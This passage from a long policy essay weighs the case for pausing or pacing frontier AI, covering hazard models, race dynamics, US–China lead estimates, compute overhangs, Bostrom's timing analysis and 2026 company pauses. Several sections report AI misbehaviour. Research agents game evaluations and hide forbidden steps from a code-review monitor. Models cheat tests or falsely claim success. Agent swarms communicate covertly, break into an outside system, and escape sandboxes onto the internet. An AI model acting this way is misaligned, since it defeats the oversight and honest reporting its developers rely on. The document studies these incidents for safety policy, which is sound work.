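In terms of the formula, Amodei is claiming that m was close to zero in 2023 and is much larger now. But w was also close to zero then, because the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. If the remaining hazard was 1.0 and the current hazard was one in 10,000 a month, a pause would have lowered the risk as long as safety research removed more than 0.01% of the later hazard each month. His argument therefore suggests that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, not that it would have made people less safe. To call it a mistake, he also has to count what people would have lost by waiting.

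The comparison with bacteria could also mean that lessons from weak models are no use for strong ones. Gan tested how much this matters by comparing different dates for a year's pause in which the company moves all its capability research compute to safety. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its lessons last, the best time to pause is at the start, which lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. If instead productivity triples and half of the knowledge becomes useless over the period, the best time is about nine months in, which lowers the risk to 27%, but a pause at the start still lowers it to 30%.

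Waiting for better models to study therefore improves the result by only about three percentage points, even with both assumptions in its favour. Gan's period begins with AI that can automate software engineering, so this comparison doesn't show whether 2023 was too early. It does suggest that expecting safety research to become more productive is not enough reason on its own to delay a pause. In a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom favours a late pause under many assumptions, with fast progress to human-level AI and then a short wait before full deployment.

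In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about the present situation and argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He does not think people are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI systems speed up the research. He calls the companies' plans for that "nebulous".

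Part of this disagreement is about how much risk to accept. Gan's figures imply that a company that paused at the start, and kept only its usual 5% of compute on safety research, would cut the risk from 75% to 40% after one year, about 18% after two and about 5% after four. This fits both Amodei's claim that a year or two greatly reduces the risk and Lifland's claim that making it small takes several years. The figures for longer pauses are probably optimistic, because they assume that every month of research removes the same share of the danger. If researchers make the easy discoveries first, work in the third and fourth years will remove a smaller share.

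But Amodei also believes that the risks can become "very small" with the right choices, and Lifland reads him as thinking that a slowdown in the United States might be enough. They do disagree about how productive safety research is. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds that Amodei's proposals would not provide even the extra year or two he hopes for.

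The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic recently used a six-week delay to its next model to move staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is at least a practical answer to Amodei's old question. But the number of fixes is little evidence of how much safer anyone is, because it doesn't show how many of the issues were serious. A company could fix thousands of minor faults without making a loss of control any less likely.

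### AI systems as safety researchers

Safety research may become much more productive if AI systems can do it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten known faults in language models, including deception, inventing facts and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Two of the three researchers worked with Anthropic, and the study's AI agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8.

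Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They surveyed earlier research, then proposed training methods and tried them on small open models with a few billion parameters. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the results on several safety benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks were used but could not see the questions, and they were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that significantly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

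For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents did not know about. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also made the models behave better in almost all simulated conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the fault. The variety of benchmarks mattered because when the agents tried to improve only one score, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

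Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, who had spent an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get there. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150.

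The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. But being able to make so many attempts is also the agents' main advantage. In a separate comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

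The last experiment came closer to how a company might use such agents. A slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 by writing training data for it. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best reached 65% on a test of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training, and needed only about 2,400 training examples. Before Sonnet 5 began, the early version had already received some training with data relevant to alignment.

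No AI system could have done this in 2023, which supports Amodei's view that time for safety research is worth more now. If agents can try hundreds of methods in two days, m may have risen considerably for faults that people already know how to measure. A pause would then give more protection per month.

We can't tell from these results how much more, because benchmark scores don't measure how far the hazard has fallen. The ten faults are also convenient to study, since each experiment on the small models took only half an hour. Some faults may appear only when an AI agent works on its own for days, and testing for those would take much longer. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last when a model goes through extensive further training on other tasks. If they don't, knowledge is lost, and Gan's plan then needs research to be more productive.

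Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. A company that automates both kinds of research could therefore fall further behind on safety, even while its safety research speeds up. This is a reason for pausing capability research while AI agents work on safety.

The agents sometimes cheated, and a monitoring system flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents created training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden step from the AI system that reviewed their code. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported as results came from confirmed cheating. But they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate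 the evaluation itself.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could produce convincing but false evidence of safety even if no AI system deliberately sabotages the work. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and include Geoffrey Irving, who proposed the experimental pause by a single company.

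The argument starts from a distinction between "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code that runs, has a clear test of success. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what an experiment on one model implies about a much more capable one, needs judgement. In some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, so people can't reliably tell good work from bad. Capability research has fewer of these tasks, because developers can usually measure what they are trying to improve.

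The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues did tasks that were close to crisp, since benchmarks could show whether a method worked. But before anyone uses a more powerful model, somebody has to estimate how likely it is to be pursuing a hidden goal. No benchmark can measure this directly, because nobody can safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty and experiments on weaker models, and judge how strong that evidence is.

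Even sound pieces of evidence can add up to a false conclusion. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a model's hidden goal. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, that chance can be as high as 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make this problem worse, because agents with the same training are likely to have the same blind spots.

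Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI agents' mistakes will be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. An agent might also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think of, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test that it is being watched. The agents of 2026 are also unreliable in more obvious ways. When developers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. In similar conditions, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time.

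Most sciences recover from such errors by trying things out. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. The mistake lasted for decades and did little damage. But if people mistakenly believed that a powerful AI system was safe, they could deploy it and might then have no chance to correct the mistake.

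This adds a danger that the formula leaves out. In the earlier example, a year's pause raises the risk from 63% to 67% if safety research achieves nothing and everyone knows it. If people wrongly believe the research has succeeded, they may also go ahead with a model that they would otherwise have held back. Gan's ceiling has the same weakness, since it needs outside assessors to judge how high the hazard is, which is exactly the kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues think people get wrong.

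The two papers are compatible, and Chen and colleagues cite the institute's argument as part of the reason they chose faults that existing benchmarks measure. Together, the papers suggest that an extra year would be enough to fix many of those faults, but it is much less clear that it would be enough to find out whether a superintelligence is safe. Lifland's "many years" is easier to understand if finding that out takes up most of the time.

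Researchers could use some of the extra time to find out how well safety research works, for example by checking whether a fix developed on one generation of models still works on the next. This could make a delay safer and also reduce the services customers lose. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who knows only that safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed needs a plan in which customers lose 13% of five-year services. If the regulator knows that it is at least as productive as assumed, the loss can fall to 4.1%, with about seven and a half months of safety research at the start instead of a year.

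## When delay backfires, and what it costs

Most of the calculations so far assume that the developer who waits is the only one building AI. In practice, other developers keep working, chips accumulate, and people die of diseases that a successful AI might have cured. Any of these can make a delay dangerous, or make its harms outweigh the safety it adds.

### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where every precaution slows a team down. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

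A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams are competing and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain and the loss balance, at s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

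The table uses the model's formulas with μ = 2, so dropping every precaution helps a team as much as raising its capability by half the possible range.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
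| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster likelier in this model. More surprisingly, so does public knowledge of every team's capability, because the leading team then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With enmity e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a precaution level of s = 0.3 and accepts a 70% risk of disaster. This result counts against proposals for governments to measure and publish what each company's models can do, although an agreement not to race would be hard to enforce without such measurements.

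A developer that slows down to be careful in a race like this will probably lose to a team that takes more risks. But if one of five teams in the model with e = 1 drops out, and nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk falls from 60% to 50%, because all the teams are equally willing to cut corners. The model therefore doesn't show that careful developers should stay in.

### How long the United States could wait

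When American companies make the argument about rivals, they mostly mean China. Anthropic warns that if China overtook the United States, authoritarian governments would shape the rules for AI, and the best models would make large-scale automated repression possible.

How much this limits an American slowdown depends on the size of the American lead. The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at about four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that China's top models lag "by several months or more", and that export controls and limited capital hold back its labs' compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy, in which China would accept being one to two years behind for the decade or so it needs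 to catch up in chipmaking.

If the Americans stopped, China would need longer to catch up than the time it is now behind, because much of its progress comes from the United States. Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American models (distillation) and use algorithms that Americans discovered. As they got closer, they would have less and less left to copy.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion to the paper on ceilings and deadlines, turns this into a formula. Let u be the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader halts. If the follower was keeping pace until then, the leader stays ahead for

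(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

times its original lead. With u = 4 this comes to about 2, so a six-month lead lasts twelve months. A follower that copies nothing would close the same lead in six. Nobody has measured u. Gan chose it to fit the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the paper is no independent evidence for them.

In Gan's scenario, the risk of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, puts its research compute into safety, and then resumes. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by using its own for defence. This assumption affects the risk more than almost anything a regulator could choose. If the follower's AI instead stays dangerous until the follower has finished too, the same pause only lowers the risk from 99% to 94%.

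Some ways of slowing down are worse than racing. In Gan's model, capping the monthly hazard lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the combined risk from the leader and the follower from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower then catches up at a high level of capability. A fixed limit on the share of compute for capability research, with a quarter of compute going to safety, spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the combined risk to 41%. The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late, because more capable AI systems could then help with safety research. That benefit is real, but Gan's result suggests that delaying late is a bad strategy for a country that slows down alone.

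The AI Futures Project still favours an American slowdown, even if China doesn't join it. The United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it, and China might decide to slow down too. American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so if they race to superhuman AI, China may get it immediately afterwards. Slowing down while improving security might leave the United States further ahead. In Gan's scenario, if the follower copies the leader at half the rate, it takes 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12.

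Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. By the estimates above, negotiators would have about a year.

### Why an agreed pause gets harder to keep

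If both countries stop, neither gains on the other, and the pause can last longer than a year. Gan calculates a risk of 27% after a shared pause of 12 months, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause. The longer it lasts, the more compute a country can put into its research if it secretly breaks the agreement, and the faster it catches up.

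At the start of the pause, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch the frozen leader. If it complies for a year before cheating, it needs 8.61 months, and after two years it needs 5.74. An inspection system that detects breaches within ten months is therefore fast enough at the start, but a year later the follower could overtake the leader before the breach is detected.

Gan then asks how long both governments would want to keep such an agreement. Each gains from a shared pause, because it lowers the risk and saves the cost of racing, but each would gain more by advancing secretly while the other waited. Inspections deter this if they are likely enough to discover a breach in time. In Gan's example a 32% chance is enough, since a country that is caught ends up back in a race. As the catch-up time shrinks, keeping the chance at 32% takes more inspections per month, and both countries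 pay for them. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, the inspections cost more than either country gains from the pause. The follower's catch-up time reaches that point after 18.9 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is still worth its cost to both |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries also commit to the same safety research, with checks | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
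| Inspections cost twice as much | Never worth it |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and copies nothing | Never worth it |

Two governments that planned a 36-month pause on these terms would need to review it well before month 19. At the review they could agree on faster or cheaper inspections, or on an earlier restart. A fixed standard of inspection would fail even if nobody cheated and the gap in capability never changed.

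The dates deserve little trust. Gan made up the values that the two governments place on survival and control, and says that they aren't based on evidence. The example also treats being overtaken as decisive, but in the same simulation a leader that waits the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. Even with better numbers, the time to respond would probably still shrink for as long as compute grows.

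A very dangerous race also weakens the leader's threat to restart. If racing carries an 80% risk, the leader may prefer to keep waiting even after it discovers a breach, and then the threat deters nobody. Under the scenario's own risks, which are higher than the example's, the threat becomes believable only after six months of shared safety research, and the agreement is worth keeping only from about month 6 to month 10.

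### Chips and algorithms that accumulate

Growing compute can cause trouble even if everyone keeps the agreement. In a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, argued that pausing AI would probably backfire. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause. When it ended, companies could train far larger models at once, and capability would jump instead of rising in steps that people could learn from. People call this stored-up potential an "overhang". Belrose also expected safety researchers to learn less if they could study only old models, and capability research to move to countries with looser rules.

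David Manheim, who defended a moratorium in the same debate, had in mind a lasting international system for deciding which models are safe to build. Such a system would not lift its limits on a single day and let everyone catch up at once. Later that year, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found no clear example. This is somewhat reassuring, but few other technologies improve as reliably as AI does when people add more of one input.

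In Gan's model, an overhang could cancel much of a delay. A company that resumes at full speed after a one-year pause completes what would have been 18 months of development in 11.2 months, and after a two-year pause, in 6.5 months. The one-year pause therefore postpones the final stage by only about five months, and the two-year pause by about twelve and a half.

An overhang on this scale cancels more than half of a year's delay, but the strongest AI still arrives later than it would have without the pause, which is a gain for anyone who only wants delay. Belrose's worry applies better to the second half of the gain in capability. In the same model, that half takes three months at full speed and only about two after a year's pause, so people have less time to notice that something is going wrong. They would at least enter that period with an extra year of safety research.

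Recent trends suggest that an overhang would build quickly. Gan's earlier paper cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks such trends, estimated in 2024 that about every eight months, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models. If both trends continued during a pause on large training runs, the largest possible run would be about 11 times as powerful after one year (4 × 2.8) and 128 times after two (16 × 8).

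This estimate is probably too high for compute. Training runs grew partly because companies spent more on each one, and a company barred from training has less reason to buy chips. It would still want many chips to serve customers, though, and could switch them to training later. The estimate for algorithms could be too low, because it comes from years when AI systems contributed little to AI research.

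The size of the overhang depends on what stops. A pause on training alone leaves the largest overhang, since researchers can prepare the next model while they wait. Lifland reports that, in his group's modelling, postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Even if a pause sends all compute to serving customers, people can still make models cheaper to run, and companies might generate training data in advance.

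A pause that also limits new chips and algorithmic research would store up much less potential for sudden progress, but it is harder to enforce. The simpler remedy is to end the pause gradually, with a limit on training compute that rises each month. This only works if somebody can still enforce the limit after the pause. The AI Futures Project worries that an international agreement could collapse and leave unused compute as "dry tinder" for very fast progress, so its plan for such an agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction". It considers this less important for a slowdown in the United States alone, which could not last as long and so would store up less.

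### Ten million years or a few months

Bostrom has made the best-known case for accepting a very long delay and, more recently, a case against one. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that if people could one day settle the surrounding galaxies, every second of delay in developing technology means that an enormous number of possible lives are never lived. Bostrom still put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1% of the opportunity, while extinction would waste all of it. He concluded that, for a utilitarian who counts possible future people equally with everyone else, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

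Bostrom's 2026 working paper on the timing of superintelligence counts only people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, since some 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will follow. In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which means about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching at once increases life expectancy when

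(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If a successful superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

People could also delay the launch, so Bostrom calculates how long they should wait while safety research lowers the risk from AI. With an average of 40 years left to live, each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's wait. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by about a tenth of its current value each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by nearly five percentage points, so that year is well worth waiting. The best time to launch is after nine or ten years, when the risk is about 19% and another year would lower it by only about two points. If the risk starts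 at 20%, people should wait a few months.

In most of the cases Bostrom tries, the best delay is less than ten years. The longest delays come when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because a long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast and achieves too little if it is very slow. In some versions, hurrying is best. In one, human-level AI would arrive in five years by default, but launching it after 1.3 years is best for people now alive.

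These results depend on people's prospects without AI. If ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing by 90%, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because most people would live to see it. Old and sick people gain more from an early launch than young, healthy people, who can wait longer. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch earlier.

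Most people would not accept a 97% chance of death for a small chance of a very long life. Bostrom points out that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He therefore adds versions in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. With the curve he takes from health economics, and no discounting of the future, the highest acceptable risk falls only from 97% to about 93%, which is still far more than people accept in practice.

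Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should stop unconditionally. He reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent". Bostrom doesn't offer the paper as a complete answer. He writes in the preface that he had planned to add an analysis from the point of view of existential risk, but put it off to future work "which might never get done".

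The two papers are easier to compare if both are used to calculate the longest delay worth accepting to lower the risk from AI by one percentage point. The figures for people now alive follow from the 2026 paper's simplest assumptions.

| Who counts, and what a successful AI gives them | Risk now 10% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, 1,400 years of life each | 5–6 months | 10 months | 5 years |
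| People now alive, 60 years of life each | 20 months | Any delay; better never to launch at this risk | Any delay; better never to launch at this risk |
| Everyone who might ever live | Over 10 million years | Over 10 million years | Over 10 million years |

The answer varies by a factor of millions depending on whose interests count, which no evidence about AI could settle. For people now alive, it also depends on the level of risk. The higher the risk, the less they lose by waiting, because they would be less likely to survive the launch and enjoy the benefits. A year or two of delay that lowered the risk from 75% to 40%, roughly as in Gan's scenario, would be worthwhile in every row of the table.

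### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones first asks how much risk people should accept just to become richer, setting aside the possibility that AI also lengthens lives. In one example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and people decide how long to keep using it. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, because 10% of a year's consumption is then worth more than 1% of a year of life. Jones starts with a year of life worth six years' consumption, so people should use AI at first. As they get richer, extra consumption means less to them and life becomes more valuable by comparison, so they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

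How long they should use AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being, they should use AI for 40 years, which carries a 33% chance of extinction and makes them about 55 times as rich if they survive. If the value of extra consumption falls somewhat faster (a curvature of 2 instead of 1, in economists' terms), they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. Economists commonly use both assumptions.

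As Bostrom notes, people in Jones's model should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. So the case for accepting a large risk rests mainly on AI making people live much longer. Someone who doubts this, or who thinks less dangerous AI could provide most of the same medicine, has little reason to accept that risk.

A slowdown also doesn't have to mean giving up all of AI's benefits, since people can keep using existing models. IFP, a think tank that promotes innovation, warns that AI should not be slowed lightly, because more advanced systems could bring growth and cures. It would restrict particular kinds of automated AI research only once they crossed a threshold of serious risk. It suggests that companies then move compute and staff from that research to running existing models and finding new uses for them.

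## Slowing under conditions: company pledges and the pacing proposals of 2026

IFP's threshold rule is a conditional pause. Development continues until a test reveals a stated danger, and then a named activity stops until a stated safeguard exists. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can agree on such a rule, because those who think the danger is remote expect never to have to stop.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, extends this to several developers. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research, the other developers are told and pause similar work, and they all resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions. In the weakest, only public pressure makes developers pause. In the second, developers agree with each other to pause under certain conditions.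 In the third, one auditor tests every developer's models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

With a single auditor, a company might have to stop because of a danger in a competitor's model. This looks unfair, but otherwise a company that finds a danger in its own model stops alone while the others catch up, which gives companies a reason not to look very hard for dangers.

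### The pledge that Anthropic made and dropped

Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first policy of its kind. The company sorted AI models into levels according to the harm they could do and matched each level with safeguards. It promised to test its models whenever their effective compute (raw compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold and at least every three months, even during training. If a model reached a level whose safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training more powerful models until those safeguards were ready.

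This pledge relied heavily on trust, since Anthropic chose the tests, ran them and decided whether a model had passed. But the pledge did not depend on Anthropic's lead over its competitors.

That changed with the third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. While it has such a lead, the company must still delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

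Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build and Anthropic is three months ahead. Under the 2023 policy it would have waited the full year, but under the new one it waits three months and may then go ahead without the safeguard. A three-month lead is realistic, because Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The change follows the same reasoning as models of racing, in which a careful developer that falls behind may leave the field to careless ones. That reasoning may be correct, but the change makes the pledge weakest in a close race, when every company is most tempted to skip precautions.

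It is also in tension with Amodei's unconditional promise to stop if he concludes that nobody can build AI safely. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since Anthropic could lack a safeguard for one model without concluding that safe AI is impossible. But they leave outsiders with two different answers about when Anthropic would stop.

### Why positions moved in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, some of them broke into Hugging Face without being told to. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they should have been unable to communicate. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

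The incident did little damage, but Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss it for that reason. He also thinks it would be a mistake to treat it as one company's failure, because similar but less severe things had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. That would fall far short of extinction, but he expects the possible damage to keep growing if capabilities grow and safeguards don't.

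His second reason for changing his mind was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. METR's later review of Anthropic gives this some support. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the company's recent speed-up to AI doing AI research. It also reports that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

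Employees had acted before their chief executives. In a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier", quoted by the AI Futures Project, they asked for government support for an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the ..." of automated AI development. They asked only for the ability to slow down, so someone who thinks that AI should proceed at full speed for now could still sign. Anthropic later said that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed, according to Fortune (2026).

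### Four pauses

Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced two pauses.

| Company and month | Trigger | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | An unreleased model escaped its sandbox | Reinforcement learning on its latest models in preparation for release, and its largest planned run of this kind | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
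| Anthropic, August | Break-ins during cybersecurity tests, at OpenAI and at Anthropic itself | Outside cybersecurity tests and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

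A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment, and reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety during the August pause. The dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and from Axios. Anthropic described its own August measures in a post on August 31.

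OpenAI's September pause was the nearest of the four to a conditional pause, because the company said that it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They succeeded. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found software flaws that nobody had known about, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its monitoring and restarted. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that frontier training now runs without internet access. (NDTV also dates the original incident to 2 September, but a pause that ended on 1 October after 11 days must have begun on the 20th.)

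Eleven days were therefore enough to find and fix real problems, which is more than most sceptics of pauses would have predicted. But these repairs only make it harder for an agent to escape and don't make it less likely to try, which is what would matter most with a much more capable system.

The other weakness is that OpenAI decided when to stop, what would count as safe enough and whether it had met that standard. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had reported the day before that they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had told Fortune in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not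 ad hoc decisions to slow down. It also seemed to him that serious preventative controls were still missing.

Anthropic's November delay was different because no incident had prompted it, according to The Straits Times. The company began the delay as a precaution and says it will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January. It has also held back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

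### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's September 2026 essay proposed a system to replace such decisions. Pacing, as he described it, means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan had three steps.

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
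2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify compliance. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China in the meantime.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The other two need agreement from others, and the second may also need a change in the law or at least government approval, because competitors who agree to limit their output may violate antitrust law. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging".

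The evaluators matter more than their modest description suggests. If METR had staff inside OpenAI with full access, the public would not have to take the company's word for when a pause began, what it covered and why it ended.

In the November essay, Amodei wants Congress to require outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help build its successors, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially. Finally, he proposes pacing development by letting the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

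That last rule is a legally binding conditional pause. It is close to the promise Anthropic made in 2023 and dropped in February 2026, except that it would bind every American frontier company. The two positions are more consistent than they look, because a company that fears losing its lead by keeping a promise alone need not fear losing it to American competitors who must keep the same promise. The rule would not cover Chinese companies.

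Amodei can propose such a rule and still call a pause infeasible and undesirable because he expects developers to pass the tests. But a conditional pause lasts as long as the condition goes unmet. If nobody learned to make a sufficiently capable model safe, and the government applied the rule honestly, frontier training would stop and not resume. The rule would then have much the same effect as the halt that campaigners want. Amodei and the campaigners therefore disagree partly about what the tests would show and partly about whether a government could be trusted to act on a bad result.

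Amodei also says federal rules should generally set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with them should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes. Zvi strongly agrees with both points.

### What each tool limits

The proposals differ in what they restrict and in what someone must judge for them to work. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have estimated how long some of the proposals would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

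| Tool | What it limits | What someone has to judge | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Use of a new model to build later ones | Whether the model is significantly more capable | About 2 months to automated AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | The same | The same | About 2 weeks; about 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | The start of that run | Nothing, once the company has set the date | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
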